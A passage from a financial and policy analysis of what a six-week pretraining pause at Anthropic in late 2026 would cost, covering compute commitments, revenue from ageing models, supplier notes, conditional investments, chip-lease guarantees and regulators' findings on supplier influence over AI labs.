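Anthropic could also save money without finding new customers, by using training chips for some of the work it does on short-term compute. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks. It could buy less of this compute if it had not already signed for the extra capacity.

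Some chips would be harder to move. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. It might not want to open these to ordinary customer traffic. Engineers may also be scarce. When Anthropic delayed pretraining in late 2026, it moved staff to safety and security work, including some from the team that runs inference.

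A lab that pauses for safety reasons may prefer to use the chips for safety research. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power for safety, so there was plenty of room for more. These chips would count as fully used in the cash account but as earning no income in the decision account, although the research might shorten the pause.

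Moving chips from training to serving customers also depends on compute staying scarce. Anthropic expects the shortage to last, and told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", CNA reports. But according to an opinion article in Observer, many companies are not ready to use AI on a large scale, and Anthropic could end up paying for computers that sit idle. Then there would be no customers for chips taken off a training run either.

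### How long an old model keeps earning

The income from redeployed chips comes from models that are getting older. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to the prospectus, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have no models that new left to sell.

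The 80 per cent is an upper limit on the share of the quarter's revenue that the lab would have lost without its recent releases, and the true share could be much lower. When a lab releases a better model at a similar price, many existing customers switch to it, and their spending then counts as revenue from a new model even if they spend no more than before. Many of them would have kept using the old model if the new one had not been released.

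Competition would still reduce what the old models could earn. The price of AI text processing has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to data from Morningstar, a financial research firm, cited by Yeni Şafak. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a lab released nothing for four months, its customers could have a free alternative about as good as its best model. A six-week pause would use up roughly a third of that lead.

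Two recent cases suggest what happens when a lab's latest model disappoints customers. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, slightly more than two months earlier but almost 20 per cent below its fourth-quarter target. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, attributes these figures to the Wall Street Journal, which blamed the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. The shortfall was about $1 billion a month.

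Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem in the third quarter. Its models had slipped against the competition, according to the newsletter thezvi, and its growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third, which would still be high for most companies. Neither case directly tests the effect of a pause, because both labs released new models.

### What a delay does to later profit

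A pause in pretraining usually affects revenue only after several months, because the lab has other models further along. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, which it considers necessary to remain competitive. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, while holding back pretraining for its next model. The pause will leave a gap in the release schedule later, which Anthropic may be able to shorten by speeding up other stages of the work.

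The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the delayed model attracts the customers who left, or would have joined, during the delay. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, says the brokerage GF Securities estimated that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October and would reach about $89 billion in December. These figures don't come from Anthropic, but they give a rough idea of the revenue growth at stake over about six weeks.

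Suppose a pause delays $8 billion a year of revenue growth by six weeks. If revenue catches up as soon as the late model comes out, Anthropic loses about $0.9 billion. If revenue stays $8 billion a year behind for a full year, Anthropic loses $8 billion. Redeployed chips might earn the $1.7 billion calculated earlier, so the pause could leave Anthropic slightly better off, or worse off by several billion dollars.

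There are reasons to expect a lasting loss. Amodei has said that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. Business customers also have an obvious alternative. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 per cent of what businesses spend on connecting their software to large language models. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If two or three of them moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's revenue would immediately fall by a noticeable amount.

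A delay could also compound if each model speeds up work on the next, so a lab that starts six weeks late may fall more than six weeks behind rivals that don't slow down. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on using its models to build better ones, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If rivals paused at the same time, a lab might keep its place and lose only what it would have earned by having each model a little sooner.

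A pause by the leading lab might also slow its followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models once they are public, so delaying those models' release would slow the Chinese labs too. That would protect Anthropic's lead over the labs that copy it, but would protect it much less from OpenAI or Google, which could release their own models in the meantime.

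A pause could also raise a lab's interest payments. UA.News reports that Anthropic can give Broadcom notes in place of rent, and that the interest rate on them rises from 9 per cent to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest for every $10 billion of notes outstanding. A six-week halt to training would trigger it only if the halt reduced revenue enough for Anthropic to miss the conditions, which are not public.

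Share prices reflect investors' expectations of a company's later profits, so they offer a weak check on these estimates. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day it announced the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The rise doesn't show that the pause was free, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares.

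### Other kinds of pause

A lab can halt other activities besides training. The table compares four kinds of six-week pause, using Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the payment rate from the worked example.

| What Anthropic halts | Payment for idle chips | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| All large training runs | Up to $3.3 billion, at the assumed 40 per cent | Profit from later models, less income from reused chips |
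| Public release of a finished model, while training continues | Close to nothing | Revenue that the model would have earned in those weeks, and perhaps customers who leave |
| Its own staff's use of a new model | Probably small | Slower research and engineering |
| All training and all use of its models | $8.1 billion | About $7.7 billion of revenue, plus profit from later models |

The two accounts can differ widely when a lab delays a release. The chips stay busy, so the cash account shows almost no waste, but the lab has already paid to train a model that is not earning anything. After Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a loss that would not show up as unused chips.

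A halt to internal use could be expensive for a similar reason. Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Without the company's newest model, its engineers could use an older one, but they would probably work more slowly.

Moving chips from training to inference works only while the lab can still sell its models. If it withdrew all of them because it had found a serious danger, both the chips taken off training and those already serving customers would be idle. A narrower withdrawal would cost less. If Anthropic removed every model under six months old, up to about $6.2 billion of revenue would be at risk over six weeks, based on the 80 per cent figure. Many customers would presumably accept an older model for that long, so the actual loss should be smaller.

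### Revenue, payments due and money in hand

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and the companies that resell its models. If revenue stopped growing, the company would have to pay part of what it owes from savings or new borrowing.

In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue. If that share holds, Anthropic needs revenue of roughly $87 billion a year to cover $70.7 billion of commitments, not counting wages. GF Securities' estimate of $89 billion for December would be just enough.

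But the payments will keep growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic has reportedly forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would comfortably cover that. In both its contracts and its forecast, Anthropic assumes that sales will keep rising quickly, and it increases sales mainly by releasing new models. Its managers therefore have a reason to avoid a long pause, even when a short one would cost little.

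Anthropic nevertheless had liquidity of $146.6 billion at 30 September 2026, including cash, short-term investments and undrawn bank credit, according to UA.News. The $0.8 billion wasted in the worked example is about half of one per cent of that. Even the full $8.1 billion would be less than 6 per cent.

Most of the liquidity is Anthropic's own money. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). It reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the same period, mostly from a non-cash change in the accounting value of its convertible notes.

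The stock market listing then added to the total. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) puts the offering at $93.5 billion, and Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO* reports that a private sale of shares to business partners brought the combined sales to $119.5 billion. Some of this went to existing shareholders. Anthropic had expected to receive $84.6 billion itself, based on a lower share price than it eventually got. Adding that $84.6 billion to the September figure gives about $231 billion, more than three years of payments at $70.7 billion a year, although the company has had other expenses since September.

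How long the money would last in a pause depends on revenue:

- If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $16 billion a year short of its commitments after partner fees and marketing. The September liquidity could cover that for nine years at the current payment rate.
- If revenue fell by half, the gap would be about $43 billion a year, and the same money would last a little over three years.
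- With no revenue at all, it would last about two years.

All three estimates leave out wages and the growth in payments, so they are too optimistic for a long pause. If revenue halved once payments had reached the later rate of $103 billion a year, the gap would be about $75 billion a year and the money would run out in less than two years. Banks can also attach conditions to undrawn credit, and a lab whose revenue had just halved might not meet them. New loans would be expensive too, since Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi.

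A shortage of cash would not stop Anthropic from pausing training for six weeks, or even six months. OpenAI may be less able to pause. Its revenue is about $50 billion a year and its server bill for 2026 is reportedly close to that, but it has not published its liquidity or the payments it owes in the coming year.

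## How do suppliers' investments and guarantees reward continued growth?

Suppliers will provide some of the money they have promised to OpenAI and Anthropic only if the lab reaches a revenue target or takes more of the supplier's machines. A training pause of a few weeks would rarely put this money at risk, because the known conditions concern sales and installed capacity, not training. But a long delay to a major release, or a decision to expand more slowly, could cost a lab billions of dollars in funding.

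This kind of funding is a contingent investment, which the investor pays out or prices according to whether the lab meets stated conditions. In an ordinary share purchase, the investor pays once and cannot take the money back if the lab later slows down. Conditional funding therefore gives a lab a more direct financial reason to keep growing.

### The Broadcom notes

Anthropic owes Broadcom rent every quarter and can cover up to $42 billion of the total with notes agreed in March 2026. The notes could finance about a third of the five-year lease, which is worth $125.2 billion, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The holder can convert the notes into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name a financing partner to take part.

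Anthropic adds the interest to its debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash, as Rijo explains, so the interest earns further interest. If $10 billion of notes stayed outstanding for five years, Anthropic would owe about $15.6 billion at the normal rate of 9 per cent, or about $19 billion at 13 per cent.

The 13 per cent rate applies to notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". UA.News links the higher rate to missed revenue conditions and reports that the notes may then convert into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. A holder converting $10 billion of notes at that discount would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion. The extra $1.8 billion would come from Anthropic's other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink.

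Suppose Anthropic finishes a model, finds a dangerous capability and holds the model back for six months. Some customers leave for a rival, revenue falls below the level in the agreement, and a Breach Period begins. Once all the Broadcom leases are running, the rent will average about $8 billion a quarter. If Anthropic paid two quarters' rent with notes, it would issue $16 billion of them on the worse terms. The higher rate would add about $640 million of interest in the first year, and conversion at the discount would give the holder about $2.8 billion of extra value. A holder who converted early would give up later interest, so the two costs can't simply be added together.

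Anthropic could avoid both costs by paying the rent in cash, since issuing notes is optional. Two quarters of rent is a small part of the $146.6 billion of liquidity it had at the end of September 2026, excluding the proceeds of its stock market listing. As Rijo describes the rates, notes issued before a Breach Period would also keep the 9 per cent rate. The clause would therefore matter most after a very long pause or a collapse in sales, when Anthropic could no longer spare the cash.

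UA.News' short summary doesn't mention an exemption for delays that Anthropic makes for safety reasons, but this is only weak evidence that the agreement has none. A condition based on revenue alone would apply equally to every shortfall, whether a safety delay, an outage or a disappointing model caused it. To exempt safety delays, the agreement would need separate wording, and the two companies would have to agree on what counted as a safety delay.

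A default would be more serious than a missed revenue condition. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more in some circumstances. It warned investors that certain failures to pay or meet other obligations could make much of its lease debt due at once and, at the same time, limit its use of the notes to cover that debt. It also acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's position as both hardware supplier and financing partner.

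### Conditions on the other investments

Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026. It committed $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion depend on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo found in the contracts filed with the prospectus that Google can tie this $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets. The wording does not make clear whether Google has to enforce the targets or could choose to pay even if Anthropic misses them.

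Amazon's conditions probably work differently, though they sound similar. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes $5 billion paid immediately and up to $20 billion tied to "commercial milestones", which suggests sales. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report, which describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Rijo also notes that Anthropic blacked out "capacity units" in its agreement with Amazon. If the facility and the $20 billion are the same money, as seems likely, Anthropic receives it when Amazon installs machines, regardless of Anthropic's revenue.

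The facility expires in about May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic has a reason to take delivery of the agreed capacity before then, because a slower build-out could leave some of the credit unused.

Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI two months before its April deal with Anthropic. The Next Web calls the two deals nearly identical, but it is hard to check whether the conditions match without OpenAI's contract. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI depends on new infrastructure, and AMD's warrants are linked to OpenAI's use of AMD's chips.

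Some investments have no announced conditions of this kind. In November 2025, Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, but they gave no further details, according to InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025), a Greek news report. A person familiar with the deal said that both had committed to invest in Anthropic's next funding round.

| Investment | Sum | Known condition | Decision that could put it at risk |
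|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom in Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in notes | Worse terms if Anthropic misses revenue conditions | Long delay to a release, or withdrawal of models |
| Google in Anthropic | $30 billion of a $40 billion promise | Revenue targets, if Google applies them | Long delay to a release, or withdrawal of models |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Up to $20 billion of a $25 billion promise | Probably compute that Amazon delivers | Slower expansion of capacity |
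| Nvidia in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, under a letter of intent | Ten gigawatts of infrastructure | Slower expansion of capacity |
| AMD in OpenAI | Rights to buy AMD shares | Linked to OpenAI's use of AMD's chips | Fewer chip purchases, if the rights depend on them |
| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion together | None announced | None known |
| Seven suppliers in Anthropic, November 2026 | $26 billion | Sale alongside the stock market listing | None known after the listing |

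The last column does not list a halt to training. Idle chips still count as installed, and existing models can continue to bring in revenue. A training pause would affect the revenue conditions only later, if it delayed the next model and that hurt sales. The capacity conditions would matter more if a lab concluded that AI development should be slower for years and ordered fewer machines, because it would then lose investment it could have collected by continuing to expand.

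Losing the conditional funding from Google and Amazon would hurt Anthropic less than it once would have. If they withheld all $50 billion, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of about a fifth of the roughly $231 billion it had after its listing, before expenses since September. Anthropic says that raising money through the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that it might need more financing sooner than it had expected. If it does, the conditional money could become important again.

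### Borrowing through a chip lease

Anthropic also relies on lenders who have no direct stake in its business. In lease finance, they lend to a company that buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, so Anthropic can use the chips without paying for them upfront.

The first large deal of this kind for Anthropic, in 2026, raised $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders:

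| Loan | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above the yield on US government debt | Broadcom's backstop; repaid before the $4.5 billion loan |
| $24 billion | 5.75 per cent | Broadcom's backstop; repaid before the $4.5 billion loan |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5 per cent | No backstop; repaid last |

A backstop is a third party's promise to cover part of a lender's loss. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It would then cover what the first two groups of lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The third group would depend on Anthropic's rent and the proceeds from any sale of the machines.

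The gap between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent is a rough measure of what Broadcom's support is worth, and on $24 billion it comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound, because the lenders at 5.75 per cent also get their money back sooner. Broadcom's support also affected which part of the debt lenders would accept. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned down the unprotected part, which relied on Anthropic alone, because Anthropic had not shown them detailed accounts.

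The second deal, announced on 26 October 2026, was worth $63 billion. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says the company will provide "residual value support" equal to the senior part of the debt, which is repaid first. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior part at about $43.5 billion, or 69 per cent of the total.

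According to UA.News, Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt and the sale price of the equipment. If Anthropic stopped paying when it owed $40 billion, and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, which is 72.5 per cent of the debt. The lenders would still be short by $11 billion, and holders of the junior debt would bear that loss first.

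Data centres are financed in a similar way. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. In return for its support there, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The lawyer Gianluca Bacchiocchi suggests in *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, that Google's guarantees may also encourage companies such as Fluidstack to use Google's chips.

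Pausing a training run would not trigger any of these guarantees as long as Anthropic kept paying rent, and new equipment would continue to arrive. Lenders in the $34.5 billion deal release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment becomes available. A six-week pause would cover one or two of these stages, each adding roughly $2 billion of equipment for Anthropic to rent. Anthropic would end the pause with more computing capacity than it had at the start, and more reason to use it.

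Lenders also influence what a lab can put in its contracts. According to Clifford Chance, they check whether the customer can leave without giving a reason and whether its minimum payments are firm enough to support the debt. Banks review the contracts during negotiations and help amend them so that they can lend against them. A clause that let Anthropic stop paying rent during a safety pause would make the lenders' income less certain, so they would probably ask for a higher interest rate or a larger guarantee. Broadcom would then have to decide whether to provide that guarantee.

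Continued growth should also make the next loan easier to get. Broadcom and its financial partners plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well. If a long pause weakened Anthropic's revenue, the company would find it harder to borrow on the same terms, even if it never missed a payment.

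A higher credit rating would save Anthropic comparatively little on its $15 billion bank credit line, whose interest rate depends on that rating. The Business Times reports a premium of 0.75 percentage points at a rating of A and 1.25 points at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. If Anthropic used the whole line, the difference would be $75 million a year. An investment-grade rating would matter more because it would let Anthropic borrow from pension funds and insurers, which buy large amounts of highly rated debt.

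### How much suppliers depend on the labs

The suppliers have also bet heavily on the labs' growth. The two labs account for roughly $1 trillion of the four big cloud companies' backlog, according to The Decoder's figures, and publicly reported contracts suggest how that sum is divided among the four.

| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts | Anthropic's contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Not counted | $300 billion |
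| Microsoft | $250 billion | $44.9 billion | About $295 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $110 billion | $248 billion |
| Google | Not counted | $121.3 billion to $200 billion | $121.3 billion to $200 billion |

The higher figure for Google is the Financial Times' estimate for a five-year deal, reported in ServerNews' *Broadcom одолжит Anthropic до $42 млрд, чтобы та получила чипы Broadcom*. The four rows add up to between $964 billion and $1.04 trillion, which agrees well with The Decoder's figure. The match may be partly luck, because the companies signed or enlarged these contracts at different times and the suppliers have already delivered some of the services.

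These are sums of contracts, so they do not give each lab's exact share of a supplier's backlog. That share is especially hard to calculate for Google and Amazon because, according to capefearadvisors, both include their Anthropic contracts in larger totals without reporting them separately.

A pause in training would not by itself shrink a supplier's backlog, because the lab still owes the money under take-or-pay contracts. The supplier may even save some electricity if the machines sit idle. The backlog would be at risk if the lab could no longer pay. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that it feels like "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all this financing.

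Broadcom is less diversified than Google or Amazon. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that it would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. If both numbers are right, more than a third of that revenue would come from Anthropic. Broadcom would then have a strong interest in Anthropic's next order, which a long slowdown could delay even if Anthropic paid all its existing bills.

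Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, around $17 billion, went to Microsoft, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's revenue that year was only $13.07 billion, so it needed investors' money to keep paying its suppliers.

### Gains on the labs' shares

Investor-suppliers can also profit from a lab's growth without selling it anything. When a private lab raises money at a higher valuation, its existing investors may record a gain on their stakes. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion accounting gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its shares in Anthropic, according to its quarterly report. It did not receive that sum in cash.

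Fortune calculated that Google's stake of about 14 per cent in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion in mid-2026, at the lab's valuation of $965 billion. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about the same in November 2025, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, a Croatian news report.

For these two companies, a change in a lab's valuation can outweigh a change in its cloud spending. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year. Google would lose as much on paper if its stake fell in value by just over 12 per cent. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments during a training pause, so the pause would affect Google financially mainly through Anthropic's share price. Google would lose money on its stake if investors thought that Anthropic was losing its lead, but it could gain if they thought that the pause had prevented a costly accident.

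### When a pause protects the supplier

These arrangements give suppliers reasons to want growth, but their investments would lose value if a model caused a disaster. If a lab's model enabled a major cyberattack, for example, customers might leave, courts might award damages, and a government might order the lab to withdraw its models. The lab's shares would fall, and it might be unable to pay for compute. A supplier with both a stake in the lab and a long contract could therefore lose money on both.

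Broadcom's potential losses are particularly large. Its maximum liabilities in the two lease deals total about $72 billion, although it would owe less before all the equipment arrives and after Anthropic has repaid part of the debt. A default would also probably come at a bad time to sell the machines, especially if a disaster had reduced demand for AI.

A supplier comes out ahead from a pause if:

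reduction in the chance of a disaster × supplier's loss in a disaster > supplier's cost from the pause

Broadcom could have a financial reason to support a short pause even if it thought a disaster unlikely. If a six-week pause cost it $500 million in delayed business and a disaster would cost it $72 billion, the pause would be worth supporting if it reduced the chance of a disaster by at least about 0.7 percentage points. The $500 million is an assumption, and a higher cost would raise the threshold.

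The same guarantees give Broadcom a reason to oppose a very long pause. If Anthropic halted releases for so long that it ran out of money, the lease would fail and Broadcom would have to pay, as it would after a disaster. The credit rating agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it supported several such deals in a short period. The second deal came within months of the first, so Broadcom now has more to lose if Anthropic's revenue falls for any reason.

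Suppliers also have less reason than the public to prevent a disaster. Broadcom would count the rent it lost and the guarantees it had to pay, but not most of the harm to people unconnected to either company. A danger that could kill many people might look to a supplier like a modest financial risk if it seemed unlikely to bankrupt the lab. The supplier's estimate of that risk also depends on whether it believes the danger is real, and its managers may know much less about an unreleased model than the lab does.

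A supplier's portfolio also affects its view of a pause. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested, or promised to invest, in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three sell computing or chips to both. If Anthropic paused and some of its customers moved to OpenAI, these suppliers could recover part of their losses through OpenAI. A pause by both labs would remove that protection, so a supplier might accept a pause at one lab but resist a joint one.

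## What power do investor-suppliers have over a lab's decisions?

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board, so none of the three is known to have a formal right to stop a lab from pausing. Their power comes from things the labs need, such as more computing capacity, discounts and access to business customers. Microsoft showed how much this power can matter in November 2023, when it helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision about who should lead the company, though that decision had nothing to do with slowing the company's work.

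### Rights in the original partnerships

Most of what outsiders know about suppliers' formal rights comes from the FTC staff report of January 2025. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions in writing, which it can do without suspecting a company of breaking the law. It asked for the partnership agreements, the reasoning behind them and their practical effects, including decisions about new products, oversight rights and the subjects of regular meetings. The companies sent material until September 2024.

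The study covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff withheld many details to protect trade secrets, and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, which could mean any of the three. Where they wrote "multiple partnerships", at least one of Anthropic's partnerships must contain the term, because Anthropic is in two of the three.

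All three suppliers held significant stakes in the labs and some rights to share in their revenue, so they gained if the labs grew. A reported cap limited Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits to $92 billion. Some of the companies recognised that a supplier might one day buy its partner lab outright, while others were less receptive to the idea.

At least one partnership let the supplier's senior executives advise the lab, and at least one entitled the supplier to advance notice of important decisions. If a pause counted as an important decision, the supplier would hear about it before the public did and could argue against it, but neither right would let the supplier veto it. Staff added that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees, and that some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others.

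Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. OpenAI said it would still share its progress with Microsoft in regular meetings. Before that, one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Suppliers can also learn about a lab without a board seat. One supplier tracked its partner's revenue weekly, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. A cloud company would probably notice a large training pause in its own usage data.

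Multiple partnerships limited the labs' freedom to share benefits with other cloud companies. In at least one, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so it couldn't release a new model itself before the cloud company had it. Such a clause could hinder a cautious, partial release, because a lab that wanted to give a risky model to a few trusted customers through its own service first might need the supplier's consent. The clause would not force a release, since the lab could comply by withholding the model from both services.

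The suppliers' access to the labs' technology may affect a pause more. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. One supplier saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other, and a company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. If a lab stopped developing a method because it seemed dangerous, a supplier that had already learned the method might therefore continue developing it.

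Two of the agency's commissioners accepted much of this account but not all of the staff's inferences. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by Andrew Ferguson, wrote that the study left no doubt that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI products and markets. She dissented from the section on possible effects, in which staff considered whether the deals might make it harder for labs to change suppliers or for other developers to get computing power. She didn't argue the point in detail but referred to concerns that Ferguson set out separately.

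Holyoak also suggested studying whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that restrict speech. She was thinking of political censorship, but if a supplier can write design requirements into a contract, it could also affect a lab's decisions about safety, for better or worse.

### Large stakes without votes

The formal relationships have changed since the FTC study. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of it, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, including Microsoft's.

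Under the terms announced then, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs, which had let it claim new business before other suppliers could. It kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. This made OpenAI freer to buy compute elsewhere, but a pause would not take away technology that Microsoft already had the right to use.

Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent. Both suppliers hold Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes as having no votes "except as otherwise required by law". Under Delaware law, holders of a class of shares can usually vote on a change to the company's charter that would harm that class in particular. Amazon and Google together own about 65 per cent of Class N, so they could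 probably decide such a vote, but halting a training run would not normally require one.

Amazon would own 23.8 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but it has "elected not to waive" a cap on its ownership. Infobae gives that cap as 12 per cent, and Google's as 14.99 per cent, but doesn't explain how a 12 per cent cap allows Amazon's 14.7 per cent stake. Perhaps the cap applies only to further conversions, or the two percentages count Anthropic's shares differently.

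thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, recommends treating the convertible notes as if their holders had already converted them. That is sensible for measuring what a supplier stands to gain, and on that basis Amazon has an interest in nearly a quarter of Anthropic. It would be misleading as a measure of control, since the extra shares would presumably have no votes either. Votes on ordinary matters rest mainly with the founders, through a separate share that carries 50.1 per cent of them.

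A shareholder without votes can still sell its shares. Class N shares become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. At the offering price of $83, Amazon's stake was worth about $158 billion. If Amazon sold much of it because it disagreed with a pause, the share price would probably fall, and Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same sum. But this protest would be expensive for Amazon too, because each $1 fall in the price takes about $1.9 billion off the value of a stake of that size.

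### How the UK regulator judged influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked more directly at whether suppliers could influence the labs. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A company has a controlling interest if it holds a majority of another company's votes, and de facto control if it decides the other company's policy in practice without a majority. The lowest level, "material influence", requires only that it can significantly affect the other company's policy. To judge this, the CMA considers voting shares, board seats and other ties, such as loans or a supply contract that the other company depends on.

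The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft took part in the dispute over OpenAI's leadership. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. Because Microsoft's level of control had not risen, the CMA had no new merger to review.

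In reaching that judgement, the CMA took into account that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Two months earlier, Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI could get new capacity from other companies if Microsoft chose not to provide it.

The regulator decided that Microsoft, as an investor-supplier, could materially influence the lab's commercial policy even though it held no majority and had no vote on the board. The result therefore does not show that Microsoft had little power. Commercial policy is different from safety policy, but a decision about whether to delay a product involves both.

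In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was below the legal threshold. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and its agreements to supply compute and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive.

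| Partnership | Supplier's stake | Formal control | CMA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% after October 2025 | No board seat; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7% after the listing | Shares carry no votes | Below the size needed for a review; influence left undecided |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% after the listing | Shares carry no votes | No material influence |

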